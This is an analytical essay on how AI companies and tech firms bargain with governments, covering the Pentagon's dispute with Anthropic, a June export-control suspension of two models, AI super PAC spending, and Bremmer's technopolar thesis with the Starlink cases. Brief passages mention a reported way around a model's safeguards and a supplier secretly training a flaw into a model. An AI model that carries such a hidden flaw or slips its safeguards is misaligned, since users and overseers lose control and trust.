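These are good reasons to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. To justify a designation as well, the government needs its argument about subcontractors. Other companies sell the Pentagon products with Claude built in, and the government said that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with that risk. Lin thought that existing subcontractor rules could. Katsas thought it reasonable to make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Even if Katsas is right, that is no reason to bar a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

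Anthropic's best argument is that its designation would deter most replacement suppliers from refusing the secretary's demands, even though they could refuse in theory. Henderson wrote in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would know that refusing could bring the same designation. Anthropic was also justified in refusing to sell Claude for autonomous killing if it thought Claude would make fatal mistakes, just as an engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a use it considers unsafe. Its position on surveillance is harder to defend on technical grounds, because whether the law protects citizens well enough is a political question. Anthropic may still decline to take part, but it can't expect the government to remain a customer.

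Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. Such a rule addresses much of the concern about reliability without blacklisting any supplier. It would not stop a supplier from secretly training a flaw into a new version, but replacing Anthropic with another company would not prevent that either.

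The Pentagon turned out not to need Claude very much. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The switch took about seven months, during a war. But other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

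### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April, Anthropic gave only selected users access to a preview of Mythos. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a public version with weaker hacking abilities. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both. Fried dates the order to late on Friday, 12 June, but also says it came within one day of the release. 12 June was a Friday, so the gap was more likely three days.

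The order was an export control, a rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners or requires a license for it. It required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic might have been able to block users by country, because network addresses show roughly where users are. But it had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

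The government did not publicly explain its technical reasons. Anthropic's reply suggests that someone had found a way around the safeguards. The company called the problem limited, compared it with ones already known in other models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and denied that it was a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards. If the comparison is right, the government treated similar flaws differently. The different treatment could still be fair, since a flaw does more harm in a more capable model. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order.

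Anthropic protested the June order but obeyed it. In February it had rejected a customer's terms, which any company may lawfully do. But the June order came from a regulator, and people who deliberately break American export controls can go to prison. The government could also have tried to compel Anthropic in February, through the Defense Production Act. It never did, so nobody knows whether Anthropic could have kept its two limits if legally ordered to drop them.

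Customers abroad had even less influence than Anthropic. A French government advisory council on AI called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", a danger it said people had pointed out repeatedly in previous months. Fried describes shock among policymakers across Europe but quotes no minister, so it is unclear how far governments shared the council's alarm. Outside Europe, Indian developers also lost the models overnight, according to Constantin.

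As in the IBM affair of the 1960s, foreigners who seemed to depend on an American company found that they also depended on the United States. Anthropic publicly opposed the order, but this made no difference to European users that weekend.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls a few weeks later. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to stronger safeguards and to let the US government use its future frontier models before their public release. Fried reports these terms second-hand, so the details are uncertain. If they are broadly right, the government gained more from the settlement than from the suspension, because early access to future models lasts longer than a few weeks' suspension of two current models.

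### GPT-5.6 and Executive Order 14409

Days after the June order, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of approved partners while federal agencies tested its security. OpenAI agreed. This was formally a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. The company probably changed its plans to avoid a confrontation, as Nye and Keohane thought states sometimes do when dealing with companies. But OpenAI may have thought the tests were sensible and would have agreed anyway.

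Sources disagree about whether American developers must give the government access to new models before release. Fried writes that Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, requires such access. The Next Web calls the White House's review framework voluntary.

Later events better fit the reading that access was voluntary. If the executive order had already compelled access, the government would have had little reason to seek Anthropic's agreement to it later that summer, or to ask OpenAI for a staged release instead of requiring one. There is also a legal reason to doubt that the order compelled access, since an executive order directs federal agencies, and a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to bind private companies. Still, a developer that refuses a voluntary review now knows that the government can respond with an export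 control, so the distinction may matter less in practice than in law.

| Who | What they wanted | What they got | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Claude for all lawful uses | Other suppliers, and the right to exclude Claude | Win Anthropic's consent, or lawfully ban contractors from all business with it |
| Anthropic, in the Pentagon dispute | Its two limits and its defence business | The limits, and continued access to other agencies | Stop the exclusion from Pentagon work |
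| US government, in June | No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A worldwide shutdown, then reportedly early access to future models | Cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans |
| Anthropic, in June | To keep both models available | Their return after some weeks, with conditions | Sort users by nationality, or safely defy the order |
| OpenAI | To release GPT-5.6 | A staged release | Ignore the request without risking an order |
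| European users and governments | Dependable access | Access again when Washington allowed it | Prevent or reverse the suspension |

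## Where does an AI company's power over governments come from?

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic in 2026, while other parts of the US government still wanted its newest models. Scholars explain a company's leverage over a government in two main ways. Susan Strange asked who controls the things that everyone in the world economy needs, while researchers on business power ask how companies influence officials.

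### Strange's four structures

In *States and Markets* (1988), Strange distinguished relational power, the ability to make someone do a particular thing, from structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which others must choose. A government uses relational power when it bans a model, while a company whose software everyone else has to work with has structural power even if it never makes a demand.

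Strange divided structural power among four "structures". *Strangely inspired* (Haggart and Germain, 2025) describes them as the ability to protect or threaten people (security), to decide what gets made and by whom (production), to control access to money and credit (finance), and to create knowledge and decide who gets it (knowledge).

AI companies have the least power over governments in security. They sell useful tools to militaries and intelligence agencies, but they command no forces, and the Pentagon found other suppliers within months.

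In production, chipmakers are in a stronger position than frontier developers. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) reports that Nvidia supplies 92 percent of data-centre graphics processors and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does 65 percent of the world's contract chipmaking. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the programming interface that most AI developers use, so a government that switches to another chip may have to pay for new software too. OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly customers in this structure, since they rent their hardware.

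AI companies are also customers of the finance industry, because they need outside money to train models. Haggart and Germain argue that technology companies are gaining authority in finance at the expense of bankers, as data analysis becomes the expertise that matters most. They may be right, but this authority would not let OpenAI decide whether a government can borrow.

Frontier developers are strongest in the knowledge structure, which Haggart and Germain split into control over who may create and use knowledge and influence over whose knowledge counts as expert. OpenAI exercised that control when it released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, design or training data, and so did Anthropic when it removed evidence from METR's report. A company has the influence when ministers ask it what AI will be able to do next year and plan around the answer. The distinction is useful because a law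 can force a company to hand over documents, but officials still need someone to explain them.

Haggart and Germain also rank knowledge above the other three structures, whereas Strange treated all four as equals. The evidence from AI for this ranking is mixed. Anthropic knew how to build Fable 5 and the Commerce Department did not, yet the department took it off the market overnight. Haggart and Germain acknowledge the political scientist Carla Norrlöf's older criticism that Strange never properly explained how power in one structure carries over into another. They respond by proposing that researchers find the bargains that set the rules, identify everyone involved, and ask whose interests the result serves. This is a sensible way to study a bargain afterwards, but no one could have used it in early June to predict who would win.

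### Three kinds of business power

Srivastava and Bullock use a common division of corporate power into three kinds. Instrumental power is direct influence on decision-makers, for example through lobbying. Structural power comes from a company's position in the economy, and discursive power comes from shaping what people want or consider reasonable. Structural power is a narrower idea here than in Strange's work and mostly concerns what a government would lose if companies took their business elsewhere.

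Srivastava and Bullock then list what AI adds to each kind of power in the areas of violence, markets and rights. A state can use AI to write propaganda for individual readers, and a company can use it to watch its employees. Their list shows that AI can strengthen both sides at once. But many of the corporate examples concern power over workers, customers or competitors, and a company can have a lot of that power without being able to influence a government.

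### Campaign money in 2026

Instrumental power is the easiest kind to study because much of it leaves records. Companies lobby officials, pay for campaigns and hire people who know how government works, as Anthropic did when it hired Matt Clifford in Britain. In the United States, the most visible spending goes through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

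AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections by 6 November, according to federal filings used in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A separate tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future, the largest network on one side, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave at least that much of their own money, so their gift is better evidence of his aims than of OpenAI's. Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave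 their own money to Public First's PACs.

According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic's own money could not be spent on electioneering, although it could presumably free up other donors' money for it.

The groups on Anthropic's side, which wanted tougher rules, outspent their opponents by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, though some of their money came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. This doesn't fit the familiar picture of an industry spending money to get light regulation.

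The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future, which opposed him over the law, spent over $8.1 million against him. Three other AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores came second in the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act stayed in force.

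Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates before November, of whom 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a PAC can raise its success rate by backing people who would win anyway. Molly White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. It lost the three competitive races it picked, including a Senate seat in South Carolina where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

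Party seems to have mattered more than which AI network backed a candidate, so these defeats do not prove that AI money backfired. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and all three losing candidates were Republicans. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost.

Polls disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. A Republican pollster found that AI drove only 1 percent of votes, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Both can be roughly right, since an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the main reason for it.

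White points out that much of the PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, donors lose leverage as well as money when the PACs lose competitive races, because lawmakers will be less afraid of the next threat. Leading the Future still has over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

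### Investment and the threat to leave

A company may be able to influence a government without lobbying. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that market economies leave decisions about jobs and investment to private businesses. Governments can encourage businesses to invest but usually cannot order them to. Voters blame officials for a bad economy, so officials try to anticipate what businesses want. Nobody has to threaten them, because investors who dislike a policy invest less.

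In the first days of his second term, Donald Trump repealed the Biden administration's order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, treat this as a case of a state strengthening its companies. The repeal could also be an example of Lindblom's mechanism, if the government removed the rule to encourage investment. But Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and might have done so without Stargate.

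Suppose a rule is worth B to a government, and the government would lose L if a company withdrew over it. Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that keeping the rule would make the company withdraw. The government drops the rule when p × L is greater than B.

| Situation | p | L | B | p × L | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the threat seriously | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 20 | Drops the rule |
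| It doubts the threat | 0.1 | 100 | 15 | 10 | Keeps the rule |
| A rival would make good 60 percent of the loss | 0.2 | 40 | 15 | 8 | Keeps the rule |
| Voters come to care more about the rule | 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 20 | Keeps the rule |

With L at 100 and B at 15, the government changes its mind at p = 0.15. The company's success depends on whether officials believe it will leave, regardless of whether it really would. Companies therefore have good reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave, and governments have good reason to find out what leaving would cost the companies.

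Competition weakens the threat by lowering L, because another company can take over some of the business. It probably also lowers p, since a company that leaves loses its customers to a competitor. The Pentagon dispute shows the importance of L. Anthropic's open refusal put p close to 1, but the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and did not give way.

Competition among AI companies helps a government less when every company objects to the same rule, because the government may have no other company to turn to. Regulators therefore benefit when companies disagree. When Anthropic supports safety rules, its competitors have a harder time arguing that no developer could operate under them.

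The model leaves out important factors. A government may keep a rule even when p × L exceeds B, because giving in once invites more threats. Officials may also consider the loss to their own careers rather than the loss to the country.

### How much the United States would lose

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent. That is roughly $90 billion a year in an economy of a little over $30 trillion. The effect is small compared with the spending because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings it to about 0.6 percent.

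That is the contribution of the whole industry. OpenAI was using about 12 percent of the world's AI compute around the end of 2025. If it accounts for a similar share of the effect of AI construction on American output, its withdrawal would reduce that output by about 0.035 percent, or some $11 billion, even if nobody took over its sites. A president would dislike that loss, but it is far smaller than the loss from a recession. The industry as a whole has more leverage, particularly if a rule frightens investors and share prices fall.

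Furman's estimate covers only what AI building has added so far. Officials who expect AI to transform the economy or decide a future war will estimate a much higher L. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large", so for now most of L consists of expectations, and companies are one of the main sources of them.

### The argument about China

Companies use discursive power to influence these expectations. According to Singh and Reuel, OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration in 2025 to relax copyright limits on AI training material, arguing that this would help preserve American leadership. Leading the Future's backers likewise hold that regulation helps China.

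In the model, this argument raises L without any company threatening to leave. The loss is now the American lead over China rather than one company's investment, and p is the chance that the rule would make the country lose that lead. Few officials can check either number without the companies' help, so the companies' discursive power rests partly on their position in what Strange calls the knowledge structure.

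The companies may not have persuaded anyone. One of Trump's first orders had already made American dominance in AI official policy, so OpenAI and Google may just have been using language the administration liked. The argument can also hurt the companies that make it. If frontier AI is vital to national security, the government has a strong reason to control who gets it, as Anthropic learned in June.

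### How governments reduce their dependence

Weymouth calls the leading AI companies "digital warlords" because they control technology that states need and set the terms of access to it. States respond with measures such as export controls. They also form "techno-blocs", selective alliances of governments and companies that share critical resources and exclude others. The United Arab Emirates, for example, offered money and cheap energy and accepted American security standards in return for Nvidia chips. Germany is developing a government AI service with OpenAI that will run in the cloud of the German company SAP.

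The German arrangement should lower L somewhat, since the data and the machines would still be there if OpenAI left. The Emirati arrangement gives the country more computing power but makes it more dependent on American goodwill.

Calling AI companies "warlords" overstates their independence. Weymouth writes that they operate outside domestic regulation, but he also describes US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Those rules applied to Nvidia despite its 92 percent market share. His claim about regulation is more accurate for host states, because they depend on companies that answer to a foreign government.

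Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship between AI companies and states as a contest. They describe four modes, in which companies strengthen or weaken states and states strengthen or weaken companies. For example, DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state by supporting surveillance and following its censorship rules, and the European Union weakens technology companies with fines and transparency duties. They add that a state that gains power by using a company's technology may later be unable to govern without it. This dependence grows with each service the government hands over.

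Singh and Reuel's example of a company weakening a state is less convincing. Russian operators used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US election, but the company, now called Meta, did not set out to help them. Singh and Reuel admit that their framework does not separate deliberate acts from side effects, a distinction that is essential for judging whether a company is a principal actor.

### When companies lose

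In 2025 the industry failed to secure a moratorium on state AI laws (Semafor, *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety*, 2026), and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Under the model, a plausible explanation for New York is that p was low because few people would believe that a large developer would give up the state's customers to avoid a safety law.

Local votes on data centres are harder to explain. On 3 November voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Companies can easily build a data centre in another county, so their threat to leave was entirely believable, and the model seems to predict that they would win. But Lindblom's argument assumes that people want the investment, and seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big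 Loser of the Midterms* (2026). For these voters L is below zero, so they would prefer the company to go elsewhere.

The national government may still want the same data centres, because it benefits from the growth and computing power while the people nearby live with the noise and construction. A company can therefore have considerable structural power over the federal government and almost none over a small town in Ohio.

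An AI company's power over governments also depends on public attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical issues that voters ignore and loses much of this advantage once they start to care. AI regulation drew little public attention a few years ago, but Leading the Future helped change that by spending over $8 million against a state legislator.

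All these explanations came after the event, and the model can fit almost any outcome if we choose p, L and B once we know the result. A proper test would require estimating all three before a government decides. Officials rarely publish such estimates, and companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate theirs.

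## Do technology companies rival states as world powers?

Lindblom and Culpepper studied how companies pressure governments. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, goes further and argues that the biggest technology companies have become geopolitical powers alongside governments. He calls this order "technopolar", by analogy with "bipolar" and "multipolar", the usual words for a world with two or several great powers. Bremmer set out this thesis in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, extended it to AI in 2023 and revised it in 2025.

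### The argument of 2021

Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a summary of his own essay, argues roughly as follows:

1. Technology companies created digital space and set its rules, and a growing share of social, economic and political life takes place there.
2. Governments depend on services that these companies supply, such as cloud computing, payments, communications and, increasingly, national security.
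3. Digital space is largely beyond the reach of regulators.
4. The companies therefore hold "a form of sovereignty" over it and rival states for geopolitical influence.

His main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google forced Parler, a social network that rioters had used, offline. The companies did this without being told to by any government. The case is impressive because Trump was still the head of their home state. But they only denied him their own services, and he kept every legal power of his office until his term ended.

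The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A shopping centre also sets rules, and governments also depend on electricity companies, but nobody calls these sovereign, because a state can overrule them. In passages reprinted in Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?*, Bremmer writes that governments "do not and cannot fully control" digital space. Yet he concedes in his own summary that corporations exist only through state law, and that their servers, money and staff all sit on some state's territory. He says states have leverage over companies, and the question is whether they are able and willing to use it. Given this concession, his premises support "influence" much better than "sovereignty".

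Bremmer sorted the companies by what they want from states. Globalists want to sell everywhere with little state interference, national champions serve the priorities of their home state, and techno-utopians follow founders who expect technology to replace much of what governments do. His examples, as quoted in *This year puts Bremmer on Tech companies and geopolitics in a different light* (2022), were Apple, Facebook and Google for the globalists, Huawei and SMIC for the national champions, and Elon Musk for the techno-utopians.

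These categories overlap. Facebook was a globalist company, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, later appeared on Bremmer's list of techno-utopians. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) put Microsoft among the companies that aimed to be global players, but by 2025 Bremmer called it a national champion. The labels probably describe strategies better than companies. Woods's *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns* describes internet companies as arbitrageurs that appease one state while challenging another, depending on what benefits them.

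Bremmer also described three possible futures. Bremmer, in *Who runs the world?*, a later talk, gives a condition for each:

- Governments assert themselves and companies line up behind their home states. The digital world then splits in a technology cold war between the United States and China.
- Companies keep pursuing global growth and refuse to align. They then remain sovereign in a single, globalised digital space.
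- Governments keep losing power relative to companies, which become the central players of a technopolar order.

He called all three plausible and gave no probabilities. According to The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, in 2021 he expected a more mundane outcome, with companies as major players in the rivalry between the United States and China.

### AI and the revision of 2025

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued in *The AI power paradox* that the people who build AI are geopolitical actors whether they admit it or not. Mustafa Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection at the time. They wrote that, outside China, a handful of companies decided what the models could do and who could use them, and only those companies understood their own systems. The European Union had needed a decade or more to regulate older digital technologies, and AI was moving faster, so they expected private businesses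 to largely determine the course of AI for at least a few years, regardless of what Brussels or Washington did.

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed that companies attend summits and sign agreements on AI, while states kept a final veto. Suleyman runs an AI company, so the proposal serves his interests, though it may still be right. Companies would not be sovereign in any ordinary sense under this arrangement, because states could veto what they negotiated.

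Bremmer and Suleyman's forecast about Washington held up fairly well until the June 2026 order against Anthropic. They also expected open copies of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals. The lag is now about three months, so both companies and governments have less control over who gets the technology than they expected.

In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) concluded that none of his three futures had fully arrived. The Chinese state had taken total control of its technology sector. In the United States, several founders who once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it, partly because AI, rockets and biotechnology need government backing to grow. Musk had spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then received sweeping influence over federal staff, spending and data. Bremmer called this a leveraged buyout rather than a hostile takeover,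 since the president had agreed to it. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer therefore asks whether open societies can survive the fusion of company and state power, instead of his earlier question of whether states can contain the companies.

This is partly a retreat from the 2021 thesis, because a founder who has to capture a state evidently needs what the state has. Erin Lockwood gives a good example in the 2025 forum by Atal and colleagues in the *Review of International Studies*. The US ambassador to the Gambia pressed the country's communications ministry to license Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, under threat of cuts to American aid. Lesotho assured Washington of a licence in exchange for goodwill. SpaceX relied on American aid and diplomacy, which it does not control. Musk also left his government post at the end of May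 2025 and soon fell out with Trump in public. Bremmer had thought their partnership might fray.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is also Bremmer's best evidence that a company can decide something important by itself. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX delivered thousands of terminals within days. Bremmer thinks Ukraine might have lost the war almost at once without American technology companies. Nobody can test that, but the Ukrainian army clearly came to depend on Starlink.

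In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but they lost their connection and washed ashore. Coverage near Crimea was already off, which the Ukrainians did not know, and Musk refused an emergency request to turn it on. *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one controversial detail* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Isaacson first wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage, then corrected this within days. According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, coverage was blocked within 100 km of the Crimean coast.

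Musk first said he refused because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. A few days later he said that US sanctions forbade service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential directive to turn it on, according to The Kyiv Independent. The first reason reflects a private foreign policy of the kind Nye and Keohane had in mind, while the second is obedience to the home state. Both may be true. Bremmer stresses that even the Pentagon's pleas failed to move Musk, but by Musk's account he never received an order.

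In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious episode. In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced, Musk allegedly told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Employees deactivated at least 100 terminals. Drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to coordinate, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed, according to ARISE News' account of the Reuters investigation. Ukraine later retook the town. Reuters had three sources for the order itself. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which part was wrong.

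If those sources are right, Musk overrode a government at war, on its own territory and without warning. In the IBM affair of the 1960s, by contrast, the company carried out Washington's decision. Someone who knew only the plans of Kyiv, Moscow and Washington would have wrongly predicted the outcome at Beryslav. The leverage belonged to SpaceX, which would still have its satellites if Musk resigned, but the aim seems to have been his alone, since the order stunned some of Starlink's own employees. Alina Utrata writes in the forum that he cut access to thwart a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Reuters reported only the order and its effects and found no clear evidence of his motive.

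The US government responded to Musk as a customer. Lockwood quotes a senior Pentagon official who recalled a series of meetings on what to do about Musk, whom the department could not accuse of breaching a contract. The Pentagon's top policy official telephoned him instead. Donations and a contract with a US aid agency had supported Starlink in Ukraine until June 2023, when the Pentagon announced that it would buy the service itself, as SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) notes. That September, according to Fortune (2023), the refusal over Crimea led Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall to discuss whether future contracts should explicitly allow the military to use what it buys in war.

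SpaceX's control over the network has also worked in Ukraine's favour. Russian forces had fitted Starlink terminals to their drones, and SpaceX blocked those terminals on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. Kyiv and SpaceX had worked together on a "white list" of Ukrainian terminals, according to The Washington Times (2026), so that only the Russian ones would lose service.

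In October 2026 Ukrainian air defences lost their connection to Starshield, SpaceX's military network, during Russian attacks. Republican Senator Thom Tillis demanded a Pentagon investigation. Musk said that the US military and ultimately Trump controlled any restrictions (YAC News, *Senator who regrets confirming Hegseth demands Pentagon investigation into Ukraine Starshield outage*, 2026). But people familiar with the matter told CBS News that a decision by Musk had led to restrictions (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). Both accounts could be true if Musk made the decision and the administration let it stand.

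The Pentagon's decision to pay for the service had evidently not settled who controls it. Musk also co-leads a Pentagon weapons review, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026). If so, he has influence on both sides of the contract, the kind of fusion Bremmer described in 2025.

A company that cuts off an army's service gives every other army a reason to find another supplier, so it probably can't use this power very often. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the complaint that allies expect the service to work if they pay for it. By December, Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own systems, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026).

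### Walt and Drezner

Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, answered Bremmer within weeks and predicted that states would prevail. Extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) give his reasons. People still want states of their own, and in an emergency they turn to their government, not the head of Apple. Companies enjoy limited liability and similar privileges because governments granted them. Huawei could not get chips because a government had blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, and citizens in nearly every country are willing to fight when their state asks them to.

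Three months later, the Ukrainian government faced an invasion and publicly asked Musk for help, which weakened the point about emergencies. The point about loyalty held up much better, because it was Ukrainians who fought, while Starlink carried messages.

States also tax, but Sarah Logan argues in the forum that American technology companies are so large that even rich states struggle to tax them. A global tax deal finalised in 2021 would have helped, but the Trump administration withdrew from it in early 2025 and used retaliatory tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. The companies' ability to avoid foreign taxes therefore depends partly on the power of their home state.

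Bremmer has a partial answer to Walt in Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), which holds that governments wield power mostly in physical space, while influence in the new order comes from control over data, algorithms and servers. This argument is reasonable when the issue is what people read online, but it is weaker for frontier AI because frontier AI runs in enormous data centres that police can easily find.

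Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, written in 2022, argued from cases in which companies gave way:

- China's government asserted control over TikTok to stop its sale to an American company.
- Washington restricted chip exports to China, although this hurt Apple and Intel.
- Musk had endorsed the European Union's Digital Services Act in a video with one of its commissioners, and he did not object when the commissioner reminded him of it after he bought Twitter.

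Daniel Drezner concluded that capital depends on the state at least as much as the state depends on capital. Some of his other evidence is now out of date. He treated Meta's falling share price as a sign of decline, but Meta is now one of the five largest owners of AI compute. He also wrote before Reuters reported the order at Kherson.

In a 2025 essay, Bremmer concedes that China's companies obey the state, and he describes alignment with Washington as a strategic necessity for American ones. But he still thinks founders were shaping policy in Washington more than they were following it.

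Drezner returned to the argument in the 2025 forum by comparing how long companies and countries stay at the top. None of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from 2000 was. Among national economies, eight of the ten largest in 1980 and all ten from 2000 were still there in 2025. This shows that individual companies rarely stay on top for long, but not that companies as a group are weak. New giants replaced the old ones, and brief power can be enough, since SpaceX needed its power at Beryslav for only a few days.

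### Would-be sovereigns or conscripts

The forum's contributors disagree about how technology founders and their companies relate to the state. Maha Rafi Atal sees the founders as aspiring sovereigns who want territory as well as profits. Musk planned to turn the area around SpaceX's Texas site into a company town, Starbase, which would appoint its own environmental regulators. Praxis, a venture with Silicon Valley backers, has tried to buy and govern Greenland. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler instead see companies that the state has conscripted into its rivalry with China. Intel, for instance, embraced subsidies for making chips in the United States because it was struggling in its main markets.

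Atal mostly describes what founders want, while Taggart and Schindler mostly describe what has happened to the founders' companies, so the two views are more compatible than they seem. The founders' ambitions are real, but they have had little success so far. Praxis has not obtained Greenland, and Nevada's governor soon dropped a plan to let technology companies set up local governments with their own courts and taxes.

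Utrata thinks the newer kind of power is control over the computers that states run on, which people miss when they look for territory. A company that hosts a government's systems can switch them off without persuading any official. Logan reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 63 percent of the world's cloud market, and that Indonesia moved its whole immigration service to Amazon's cloud. This is the forum's best support for Bremmer's second premise. But Utrata has to speculate about cloud companies using this power against governments, and her main example is Starlink.

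Bremmer's revision, which came out seven months before the forum, is close to Atal's view that American founders capture the state and to Taggart and Schindler's account of why those founders need it.

### How the predictions have fared

| Bremmer's expectation in 2021 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technology companies gain influence as more of life moves online | Correct, and AI has added to it |
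| Technology cold war, with companies behind their home states | Mostly correct, though some founders gained more influence in Washington than this future allowed for |
| Globalised digital order, with companies independent of states | Wrong |
| Technopolar order, with companies as the central players | Wrong so far |

Bremmer thinks the cold war scenario has not come true either, but his own description of 2025 is close to it. In his account, companies are moving towards their home governments and most other countries are under pressure to pick a side. The June order against Anthropic also fits that scenario better than a technopolar one. But the split is incomplete, since anyone, including Americans, can download Chinese open-weight models.

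Bremmer's claim that companies hold "a form of sovereignty" is harder to assess, because he does not say what would count against it. If he means that a company sets the rules of its own service, the claim could hardly be false, since every online shop does that. But companies do not have supreme authority, if that is what he means, since China has subdued its technology companies and the US government took Anthropic's models off the market overnight.

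An intermediate version of the claim can be tested. Under this version, a company is sovereign in a field if it can make a decision there that an interested government cannot reverse in time. If Reuters' sources are right, Beryslav supports the claim in relation to Ukraine, while the June order is evidence against it in relation to the United States. The refusal over Crimea is weak evidence about the United States, because Washington apparently never gave an order. The Starshield outage could be more informative. If the Pentagon wanted the connection restored and Musk kept it off, a company overruled its home state during a war. If Trump wanted it off, SpaceX acted for Washington, roughly as IBM once did in France.

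## How do governments control their AI companies?

The US government has many ways to make a company such as SpaceX comply, and most of them also work on frontier AI developers. The mildest attach conditions to government purchases, while the harshest lets the government take over the company from its owners. China has long used more of these methods than the United States, but the gap narrowed in 2025 and 2026.

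### From purchasing to ownership

| Tool | What the government gets | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Its own terms for the systems it buys | The right to turn the contract down |
| Disclosure law | Information about risks and accidents | Every decision about what to build and release |
| Licensing | A veto over a training run, a release or an export | Freedom in everything that needs no licence |
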